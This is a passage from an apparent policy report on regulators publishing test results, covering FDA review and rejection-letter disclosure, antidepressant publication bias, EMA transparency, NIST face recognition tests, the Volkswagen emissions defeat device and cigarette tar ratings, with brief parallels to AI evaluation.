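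Congress also required the package to include the documents FDA staff wrote during the review, the drug's labelling and a summary of every discipline's conclusions. The summary must note critical issues and any disagreements with the company or within the review team, and explain how the staff resolved them. The package must also name the staff who took part in the decision, if they consent, and include a separate review by any senior official who disagrees with the summary. Congress also adopted the staff manual's old rule that managers may not alter a final scientific review.

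The FDA's duty to publish its reviews allows much less discretion than the duty behind NHTSA's star ratings. The FDA cannot meet this duty with a favorable two-page summary, and because it must publish a reviewer's dissent, a manager gains little by pressuring the reviewer to keep quiet.

The duty still has gaps. It does not authorise the FDA to release trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so someone has to check every page, and the exception to the 48-hour rule applies when that work takes time. The provision sets no penalty for lateness. In its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures*, Public Citizen, the group that sued NHTSA over tyre grades, complained to Woodcock of a "concerning delay" in posting approval packages. A missed deadline at least gives such a group something definite to complain about. The largest gap is that the duty begins with approval, and Congress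 set no similar deadline for drugs the FDA turns down.

### What 74 antidepressant trials looked like from both sides

Published reviews let researchers compare what companies told the regulator with what they told doctors. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues made this comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. For 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004, they used FDA reviews to list every relevant trial the companies had registered with it, a total of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article matching each trial and asked the companies about trials for which they found none.

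The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome. Companies published 37 of those. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable by the FDA's standard, and 22 of them never appeared in a journal. Another 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, which left three that a reader would have recognised as failures. A doctor who read all the articles would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA's figure was 51%.

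Turner's group also compared how well the drugs seemed to work. They used a standardised effect size, which puts trials with different depression scales on one footing:

effect size = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / standard deviation of the scores

The articles gave a pooled effect of 0.41 standard deviations and the FDA reviews 0.31, so the articles overstated the benefit by about a third. If the standard deviation were 8 points on a depression scale (an invented but plausible number), the drugs would beat placebo by 3.3 points in the articles and 2.5 in the FDA reviews. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, switching from journal to FDA data cut the apparent effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41% for nefazodone.

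The 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues applied the same method to the four newer drugs and found that the problem had shrunk. (It counts 37 unsuccessful older trials, one more than the original paper.)

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and trials | 12 drugs, 74 trials | 4 drugs, 30 trials |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported faithfully | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
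| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Some drugs stood out from the averages. The FDA had reviewed seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The maker of desvenlafaxine published two failed trials, but in a single article that could mislead readers. It pooled the trials and handled dropouts by a method other than the planned one, and the pooled result was statistically significant. The article reported this result in the abstract but did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of the results. When the researchers pooled the two trials by the planned method, the effect size was 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance.

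These comparisons are good evidence that companies and journals together made antidepressants look more effective to doctors than the full set of trials supported. They are not evidence that antidepressants don't work, since all 12 older drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data. The size of the distortion also depends partly on which doses are counted. When the 2022 analysis was limited to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the newer drugs' effect size was 0.33 in both the journals and the FDA's data. The paper's explanation is that the approved doses are generally the ones that did well, so companies had less reason to hide those results.

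It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. From 2005 the leading medical journals refused trials that companies had not registered beforehand, and in 2007 Congress required companies to post basic results in a public database. Lawsuits and embarrassment over the 2008 paper may also have contributed. Any of these could have mattered more than the FDA's action packages. The newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. The 2007 requirement was probably weaker than it sounds, because the government had reportedly left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

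Both studies cover benefits rather than side effects, and only for drugs that the FDA had approved. Their samples therefore exclude trials of antidepressants that companies abandoned after unsuccessful testing.

### Rejection letters, with and without permission

For most of its history, the FDA kept complete response letters, which give its reasons for rejecting a drug, confidential and left companies to describe their own rejections. In 2015, agency researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to Josh Morrison's *An Incomplete Response* in Life Science Leader. Morrison runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner and wants the letters published.

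An FDA task force had proposed releasing the letters in 2010, but industry objected and the agency did nothing. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, had spoken in favour of publication but then decided against it. He later explained that the FDA lacked the staff to redact the letters, and that industry's objections had not been the reason.

The FDA changed course under Commissioner Marty Makary. In July 2025 it published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 under the slogan "radical transparency". The release was less radical than the slogan suggested, because every letter concerned a drug that the FDA later approved and most were already public in the approval packages, as Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. However, the collection was easier to search than the approval packages.

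In a second release that September, the FDA added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. Some companies adapted. Disc Medicine published the letter it had received when it announced a rejection in February 2026, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to take part, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

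In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking the agency to involve companies more in publishing rejection letters and to redact all their confidential information. The FDA stopped posting letters but did not confirm the pause until July. Days later it released 14 more, including one about a rejection that a company had announced the same day, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026).

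The dispute is partly about the law. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug applications, reported her talk in *Expert*. The FDA has pointed to an executive order that directs agencies to release scientific information with a clear effect on important policies or private decisions. Makary, who has since left office, evidently wanted a firmer legal basis, and in April he asked Congress for explicit authority to release what is in the letters. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reported that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion, but cautioned that agencies often miss such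 dates.

Critics also ask whom the letters help. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports experts' doubts about whether informing investors is the FDA's job. The doubt is reasonable, since patients can't take a drug that the agency has rejected. But patients do decide whether to join trials of such drugs, and other companies can avoid repeating an expensive mistake. Craven's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (2026) summarises a paper in which scholars make the argument about companies, treating rejections as a source of regulatory knowledge.

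By autumn 2026, it was hard to tell from outside whether the FDA was still releasing its complete response letters. On 2 October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the agency's commitment to being as forthcoming as possible about its decisions. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. But *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) found that by 2 December the agency had posted two letters from November, one to Capricor and one to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug.

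Summit had announced the rejection on 15 November, saying that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer and adding that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided it. Investors can now check that summary against the letter, and Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will. Companies can't be sure that their letters will be published, however, because the FDA is required to release approval packages but releases rejection letters only because its current leaders choose to. Only the release of letters has stopped and restarted. The US AI centre had similar discretion over its assessments of Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan told it to publish "as appropriate".

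### Europe publishes refusals too

The European Union adopted rules for publishing refusals more than 20 years ago. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell across the union, and the European Commission then grants or refuses authorisation. Regulation 726/2004 requires the EMA to publish its assessment report for each medicine it supports, after deleting commercially confidential information, with a summary that the public can understand. Refusals and the reasons for them must also be made public. If a company withdraws its application before the EMA has given its opinion, the agency must still publish any assessment report that exists.

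European assessors have traditionally done less re-analysis than American ones. They worked mainly from the company's clinical study reports, which describe a trial's methods and results at length, and the EMA began a pilot on analysing patient-level data only in 2022. An assessment report can therefore contain a careful critique of the company's analysis but no independent recalculation of the results.

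The EMA has partly made up for this by publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015. Companies propose redactions and must justify each one, and the EMA decides which to accept. In the policy's first year of operation, the agency accepted only about a quarter of the redactions proposed for commercial confidentiality. The policy does not yet cover patient-level data, so researchers can examine a trial's methods closely but cannot rerun the analysis.

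Policy 0070 is the EMA's own policy rather than a legal duty, and it proved easy to interrupt. In December 2018, the agency suspended publication under the policy to save staff time, because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 products and resumed publication in September 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances. Throughout the move, the EMA continued to publish the assessment reports required by Regulation 726/2004.

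Anyone can also request documents from the EMA under the EU's general access-to-documents law, and two companies went to court to limit this. PTC Therapeutics objected when another drug company requested the clinical study report for Translarna, its Duchenne treatment. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick medicine for dogs. Both argued for a general presumption of confidentiality, under which the EMA would keep entire reports of this kind secret without examining their contents.

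The companies' argument had some force, because a rival could use a study report to plan its own trials more cheaply or to support an application in a country with weaker protection for the original data. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended in 2019 that the court accept the presumption of confidentiality. The judges disagreed, ruling in both cases on 22 January 2020 that the EMA may apply a general presumption where one is available but never has to, and can examine each document instead. A company that wants a passage kept secret must identify it and explain specifically how its release would cause harm, and the risk must be foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

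The rulings matter mostly because they require the company, which knows what the pages contain, to justify each deletion. If secrecy were the default, a researcher would have to argue for the release of pages she had never seen.

### Companies pay for the reviews

Drug companies pay a large part of the cost of these reviews. Congress introduced user fees in 1992, when companies and patient groups were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application that contains clinical data, and fees cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs. The EMA gets around 90% of its budget from fees.

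A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. The fees could still influence reviews, because Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the money should achieve. The goal has mostly been faster reviews. An agency that has promised to meet deadlines, and needs the companies' support for its next budget, may hesitate to hold up a doubtful drug. Companies can also take part in deciding what the FDA publishes. Minutes of one negotiation, which the FDA posted, record an industry proposal to disclose more by adding a section to the action package about the scientific tools used in a drug's development.

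Researchers have studied whether the drugs later had more safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the odds of a company later withdrawing a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline as for other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. In *Health Affairs* in 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law over up to 16 years on the market. About 27% of the later drugs had received a serious new warning or left the market, compared with 21% of the earlier ones.

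Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, had found a much smaller difference in 2002. For safety reasons, companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months to 14. Patients benefited from getting effective drugs a year sooner, which a count of withdrawals doesn't measure. The FDA also still rejects applications from companies that pay it fees. It issued 157 complete response letters for novel products over a decade, by American Action Forum's count, although some of those drugs won approval later.

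None of these studies can separate the effect of the fees from the effect of the deadlines, because the same law introduced both. Carpenter's finding, if it holds, is about deadlines, and a fully tax-funded agency with the same targets might behave the same way. It is fair to conclude that the fees made reviews faster, that the rush may have let some risky drugs through, and that nobody has shown companies buying approvals. Cutting the fees would also be risky, because the FDA would have to find other money to pay reviewers and redaction staff. Makary nevertheless suggested lowering them in July 2025, in the same week that about 3,500 FDA employees received termination emails, as BioSpace's *FDA Layoffs, 200 Rejection Letters, User Fees and Priority Vouchers* reported.

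The next renewal is due by the end of September 2027, and Morrison expects rejection letters to be a point of contention. Drug companies will therefore be negotiating the budget of the agency that decides whether to publish their rejection letters. Morrison suggests using AI for some of the redacting to address the staffing problem that stopped Gottlieb.

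## NIST's public tests of face recognition software

NIST, the parent agency of the US AI centre, has no regulatory powers. For more than 20 years, it has tested companies' face recognition software and published the scores under the developers' names. Entry is voluntary, but developers must agree to publication before NIST tests their software.

NIST called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test until August 2023, when it split the work into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation now covers software that checks who a person is, and the other programme covers related tasks such as estimating age from a photo. NIST kept the same entry procedures, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated).

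### How NIST runs a test

A developer writes its software to fit an interface that NIST has published, then compiles it into a form that people can't easily read. NIST (2020) calls these submissions "black-box libraries" and does not describe how they work. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST first runs the software on a few sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's own machines. It then times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report.

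Developers never see the test images, many of which come from government files such as visa applications and police mugshots. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test images or contact an outside computer. If NIST catches a developer's software trying to reach a server, the agency stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports. Developers can submit only once every four months, partly because frequent attempts would let them tune their software to the hidden images by watching which changes raised the score.

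Confidentiality causes less trouble in NIST's tests than in drug regulation. NIST promises to protect the software as business property, use it only for the agreed tests and not share it without written permission. The published error rates reveal none of the code, so NIST doesn't need staff to black out pages before each release.

### Whether a developer can withdraw a bad result

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* sets the terms for developers. Under the January 2021 version for software that searches large photo collections, NIST "will publish all results obtained, along with the Organization's name", and it does not allow anonymous entries. A developer can withdraw without any public record only until NIST receives the software. After that, the agreement gives the developer no way to cancel a bad score. The developer also promises not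 to bring any claim against the government over the test.

However, a bad score can become harder to find. NIST's main results page lists each developer's two newest algorithms, and the agency moves older reports to an archive. By submitting a new algorithm every four months, a developer could push a poor result off the main page in eight months. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) dropped results from five developers under this rule. Software that crashes or runs too slowly may also get no score. NIST asks the developer for a repaired version and keeps the right to disclose a failure to finish on time, but does not promise to.

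The commitment to publish comes from this agreement. The law the agreement cites, section 272 of title 15, is a general list of what NIST may do, so NIST could end the tests or rewrite the terms more easily than NHTSA could drop its star ratings. But while the terms stand, officials do not have to decide after each test whether the result is suitable for release. The AI centre's instruction to publish "as appropriate" left that decision to officials.

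### Two kinds of error

Given two photos, face recognition software produces a similarity score, and the organisation using it sets a threshold above which the photos count as the same person. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photos of one person fall below it. NIST measures both as proportions:

false match rate = different-person pairs at or above the threshold / all different-person pairs

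false non-match rate = same-person pairs below the threshold / all same-person pairs

Suppose a test has only ten pairs of photos. The five same-person pairs score 91, 84, 77, 62 and 48, and the five different-person pairs score 66, 55, 31, 25 and 12. The error rates then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
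| 60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

A developer could therefore advertise a false match rate of zero by choosing a high threshold and not reporting how many people its software wrongly rejected. NIST prevents this by holding one error rate constant and comparing developers on the other.

*Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that the only algorithm in a 1993 US government test had a false non-match rate of 79% at a threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand. The rate had fallen to 54% by 1997, and the algorithms in NIST's first vendor test, in 2002, averaged 20%.

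These rates come from one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveller against her passport. Searching a whole database is harder, because every stored face is another chance for a false match. If the software makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match for someone who is not in the database is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If an algorithm has a false match rate of one in a million, searching 100,000 stored faces for someone who isn't among them has about a 9.5% chance of returning at least one false match. This calculation treats the search as 100,000 independent comparisons. Some algorithms search in other ways and do better than it predicts, so NIST tests searches separately.

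### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST's best-known face recognition study tested whether these errors are equally common across different groups. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and border-crossing photos.

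False match rates varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. In the high-quality application photos, false match rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos matter, although the study did not test causes. False match rates were usually two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly.

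False non-matches depended more on the algorithm and the photograph. The rate was below 0.5% for some algorithms and above 10% for others. In mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up, Black people had the lowest rates. In border photos, which were of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A claim that face recognition "works worse" for some group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error, the algorithm and the kind of photo. The researchers complained that journalists often didn't say which error they meant.

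NIST refused to average results across algorithms, comparing such a figure to the average temperature of Montreal and Miami. Instead, it published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each algorithm. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted search software with no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the "undetectable" differences between demographic groups in the most accurate products cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. Those results show that large disparities are avoidable. But NIST reported undetectable differences for certain developers' search software, and most of the algorithms it tested had disparities.

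The study also showed how a test's design shapes what developers work on. NIST had given developers demographic data since 2017, but their main incentive in its tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. The researchers planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now has a table listing each algorithm's best and worst false match rates for any group and the ratio between them.

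### The programme in 2025 and 2026

NIST paused the tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. That autumn, Congress let annual funding for much of the government lapse, and NIST posted a notice that it was not updating most of its website.

The tests resumed after both interruptions, and NIST still publishes unflattering results. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from December 2025, describes an algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. That might explain a factor of three or four, but not 200.

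By August 2026, the gaps in accuracy between developers were narrowing (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). The next month, a little-known American company, TrueSight Laboratories, rose quickly up the search rankings (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, 2026). The one-to-one results that September also had new leaders, but demographic disparities persisted (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). NIST was still publishing scores by company name months after officials had reportedly told its AI centre to stop publishing. The agency evidently had the staff and legal authority to release product results, at least on a less sensitive subject and under terms that companies had already signed.

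In October, NIST set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy that newcomers must reach before entering the search test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The rule saves computing time, but fewer of the worst products will appear in the search rankings.

A voluntary programme can stop even after a long record. NIST relaunched its tests of fingerprint searches in September 2025. An executive at the fingerprint company Tech5, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, said 13 years had passed since the last comparable test.

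### Why companies enter, and who pays

Companies sign NIST's terms and enter its tests mostly because their customers expect it. NIST cannot penalise them for staying away. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some buyers require one. Government agencies are among the largest buyers. FedScoop reported that US Customs and Border Protection relies on NIST to evaluate the algorithms it uses.

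Companies also use good results in marketing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in the latest search test. NIST allows this but requires companies to state that the scores are not an endorsement.

Companies that enter the tests can use their rivals' absence against them. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that in 2020 the American developer Rank One wrote that several prominent vendors had not submitted one-to-one software for three years or more and that buyers should avoid them. Rank One had an obvious interest in saying so, but absence from a public table is easy to point out. This pressure probably grew with the number of entrants, which rose from 16 organisations in NIST's 2013 test to 99 developers in the 2019 study.

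The public pays for the testing. NIST described entry to a related face recognition contest in 2017 as "free of charge", and the vendor test agreement bars developers from seeking compensation for their own time and materials. A small company or university can therefore enter without paying a laboratory, and NIST has no fees to lose by publishing a bad score. NIST does depend on Congress for money, as the 2025 funding lapse showed.

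### Prototypes, absent companies and the problem of an answer key

Face recognition developers choose which software to send NIST, whereas NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers. The developers' agreement with NIST allows them to submit software that is not in use or on sale, so a company could submit a carefully tuned prototype and sell something faster and less accurate. Rank One said in 2020 that NIST had tested the same algorithm it sold to customers, but a buyer would have to run its own test to confirm such a claim. Grother and colleagues advise organisations to use their own images to test the software they run.

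Companies that expect to do badly can stay out, so the rankings show what willing developers can achieve but provide little information about the worst software on the market. The ban on contacting servers also excludes any service that runs only on its developer's computers, which is how most closed AI models are offered to outsiders. To enter a test on NIST's terms, an AI company would have to hand over the model itself, which is usually its most valuable secret.

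Even software submitted honestly may perform differently in use. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or images from the internet, and did not examine how people act on the software's suggestions. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that the chain's system "generated thousands of false-positive matches". Rite Aid could not have learned from a low error rate on visa photos how the software would perform in its shops.

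NIST's records identify the person in each photo, apart from occasional clerical errors, so a computer can count the mistakes and repeat the same test on hundreds of algorithms. Dangerous AI capabilities are harder to test. Testers can score a model's answers to questions about biology, but they can't safely find out whether a novice would use those answers to make a weapon. Scores also depend on how well the testers prompt the model and which tools they give it, so if a model fails a dangerous task, they have to work out whether it lacks the ability or they failed to draw it out.

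## When official test figures misled: diesel emissions and cigarettes

NIST keeps its test images secret so that developers can't tune their software to them. Volkswagen (VW), by contrast, knew the driving pattern used in the main US emissions test for its diesel cars, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes it in its regulations. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory and speeds up and slows down on a fixed 1,874-second schedule while instruments sample the exhaust. VW's cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog and that researchers have linked to asthma attacks.

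### How VW's cars passed

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car in the United States. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's own Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. The carmaker runs its cars through five standard driving cycles, which simulate conditions such as city traffic and freezing weather, and submits the results. The EPA then picks some of the cars, partly at random, and repeats the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The certificate therefore depends mostly on the carmaker's measurements, with official tests as a check.

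Carmakers also had to test customers' cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The EPA itself tested a few dozen used cars a year, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress. Neither programme revealed a problem with VW's diesels.

VW's diesel cars passed because their software detected the official test. It turned the emission controls fully on while the car was on the test rollers and weakened them in normal driving. The law allows makers to weaken the controls for some reasons, such as protecting the engine from damage, but they have to disclose it. Software that weakens them in normal driving without such a justification is an illegal "defeat device". When the EPA repeated a maker's test, it could catch a false report or a faulty instrument, but repeating VW's test gave the same low reading because the cars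 did emit that little on the rollers.

The EPA gave its auditors three reasons for missing the fraud: diesels were a tiny share of US cars, VW had not disclosed the software, and the agency's checks used only the standard test cycles. The last is the hardest to excuse, because the EPA had been catching carmakers with defeat devices since the 1970s. A 1974 case involved two undisclosed devices on about 25,000 VWs. The auditors also learned that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from VW cars before anyone raised the alarm, but analysts noticed only afterward.

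### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research group, had seen reports that European diesels passed official tests but polluted far more in real driving. It hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars sold in the United States. The contract was for only about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers.

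The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them over five California routes that covered motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, ran two of the cars through the standard cycle in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results, with the federal NOx limit at roughly 0.043 grams per kilometre:

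| Car | NOx in CARB's laboratory | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| VW Passat | under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | no laboratory test | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

High emissions on the road did not prove fraud. Real driving can be more demanding than the laboratory cycle, and even the BMW exceeded the limit in the hills, while the Passat met it on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. But the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones, so the two VWs should have had an advantage on the road. They had also met the limit easily on CARB's rollers, which made the gap very hard to explain. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. That was too small a sample to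 judge diesels in general, but the results were enough to make regulators question VW about two of its models.

VW at first blamed a software fault and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the EPA kept investigating. In September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, VW admitted the cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, and VW had reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. That November the EPA accused the company of using a similar device in larger diesel engines, whose emissions reached nine times the limit. By January 2017 VW faced $4.3 billion in US penalties, and prosecutors had indicted six VW executives and employees.

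European authorities had also missed the software, although Yacobucci points out that their system relied more on government testing before a car went on sale. An official test gives little protection against a product that can detect when it is being tested, no matter who runs the test.

### Checks that makers can't predict

A week after the announcement, the EPA told carmakers to expect additional tests. Byron Bunker, who ran the agency's compliance division, warned them in a letter that the EPA might test any vehicle at a place of its choosing, under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). He cited an existing regulation, so the EPA did not need a new law to look for defeat devices in this way.

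The EPA began to vary the standard cycles, invent new ones and measure emissions on the road. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The EPA's auditors called the new tests effective but worried that they might not last. The agency had no written procedures for them, and its compliance staff had not grown even though manufacturers were submitting more applications. The auditors recommended that the agency explain its general approach to manufacturers without revealing the particular tests.

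This advice limits how much regulators should publish about their test methods. When NHTSA planned to rate cars on pedestrian protection, carmakers reasonably complained that they couldn't prepare without the procedures. A regulator can address that complaint by publishing the limit and the standard test, while keeping some of its checks unpredictable.

In Europe, emission limits had applied only to cars as they left the factory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) now requires national authorities to check vehicles already on sale, with laboratory and road tests where appropriate. Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, with a minimum of five, so a country with two million registrations must run at least 50. The authorities must also take account of complaints and of results published by recognised outside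 testers, which gives a study like the West Virginia one an official route to a regulator. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* presents the reform partly as a response to software that deceives emissions tests.

One test per 40,000 vehicles is a small sample, but it can still catch a defeat device. All the cars of an affected model usually run the same software, so testing one of them properly may be enough. A fault that affects only a few cars of a model is much less likely to be caught.

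Some of the results are public. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, tests cars itself. Its *European market surveillance of motor vehicles*, written mainly for the authorities that do the checking, gives its measurements and compliance findings for 2022. The JRC reported no violations in its standard laboratory and on-road tests for 2023. The road results are more reassuring than the laboratory ones, because VW's diesels had also passed in the laboratory. Sweden's transport agency publishes its findings too, most recently in Transportstyrelsen's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025*. In Britain, now outside the EU, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (2025) did not release results for the 33 vehicles in its 2023 programme until January 2025. A delay of a year or more matters much more to someone buying a car than to a prosecutor.

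### Cigarettes on a smoking machine

The official US figures for tar and nicotine misled smokers for decades, even though most brands used no hidden device. In the 1950s cigarette companies advertised low tar using whatever test suited them, in what became known as the "tar derby". They agreed to stop in 1960. By 1966 government health officials believed that cigarettes with less tar did less harm, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let companies advertise tar and nicotine figures again. The companies had to use a standard test called the Cambridge Filter method and could not add claims about health. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, by Peeler, an FTC official, recounts that the FTC opened its own laboratory in 1967 and reported the results to Congress.

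The test used a smoking machine that drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The FTC knew that people did not smoke like this and said in 1967 that "No two human smokers smoke in the same way." It wanted to compare brands fairly. Someone who switched from a cigarette rated at 20 mg of tar to one rated at 10 mg would take in half as much tar if they smoked both in the same way.

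That condition failed, partly because of how companies lowered their ratings. They used filters and faster-burning paper, and put small ventilation holes around the filter that let in air with each puff and diluted the smoke. A smoker's lips or fingers could block these holes, but the testing machine left them open unless the cigarette sat too deep in its holder. In 1977 the tobacco company Lorillard asked the FTC to insert such cigarettes less deeply so that the holder wouldn't cover the holes. The FTC refused because it had no evidence that the new depth would be closer to the way people smoked, and because a change would have broken continuity with its earlier results.

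Smokers also changed their habits. People who switched to a low-rated brand tended to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to, a response called compensation. If every millilitre of smoke carries the same amount of tar, a rough estimate of what a smoker takes in is

tar taken in = rated tar × (smoker's puffs × volume per puff) / (machine's puffs × 35 ml)

Suppose a machine takes ten 35 ml puffs from a cigarette, 350 ml of smoke in all, and measures 6 mg of tar. A smoker who takes 14 puffs of 50 ml draws 700 ml and gets 12 mg, as much as she would get from a brand rated at 12 mg if she smoked it the way the machine does. Blocking the ventilation holes would increase her intake further. The puff counts in this example are invented.

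The Barclay cigarette, made by Brown & Williamson, came closer to what VW did. Its filter had channels along it instead of ordinary holes, and the FTC rated it at 1 mg of tar in 1981. Competitors complained that smokers' lips closed the channels, which stayed open on the test machine. The FTC agreed that its test did not measure Barclay accurately, withdrew the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 mg. Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 mg and, when the FTC sued, argued that the whole rating system was deceptive. A federal court rejected that argument in 1983. The judge accepted that compensation complicated the ratings but found that the company had not shown that a better test was feasible.

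### From the FTC's laboratory to the industry's

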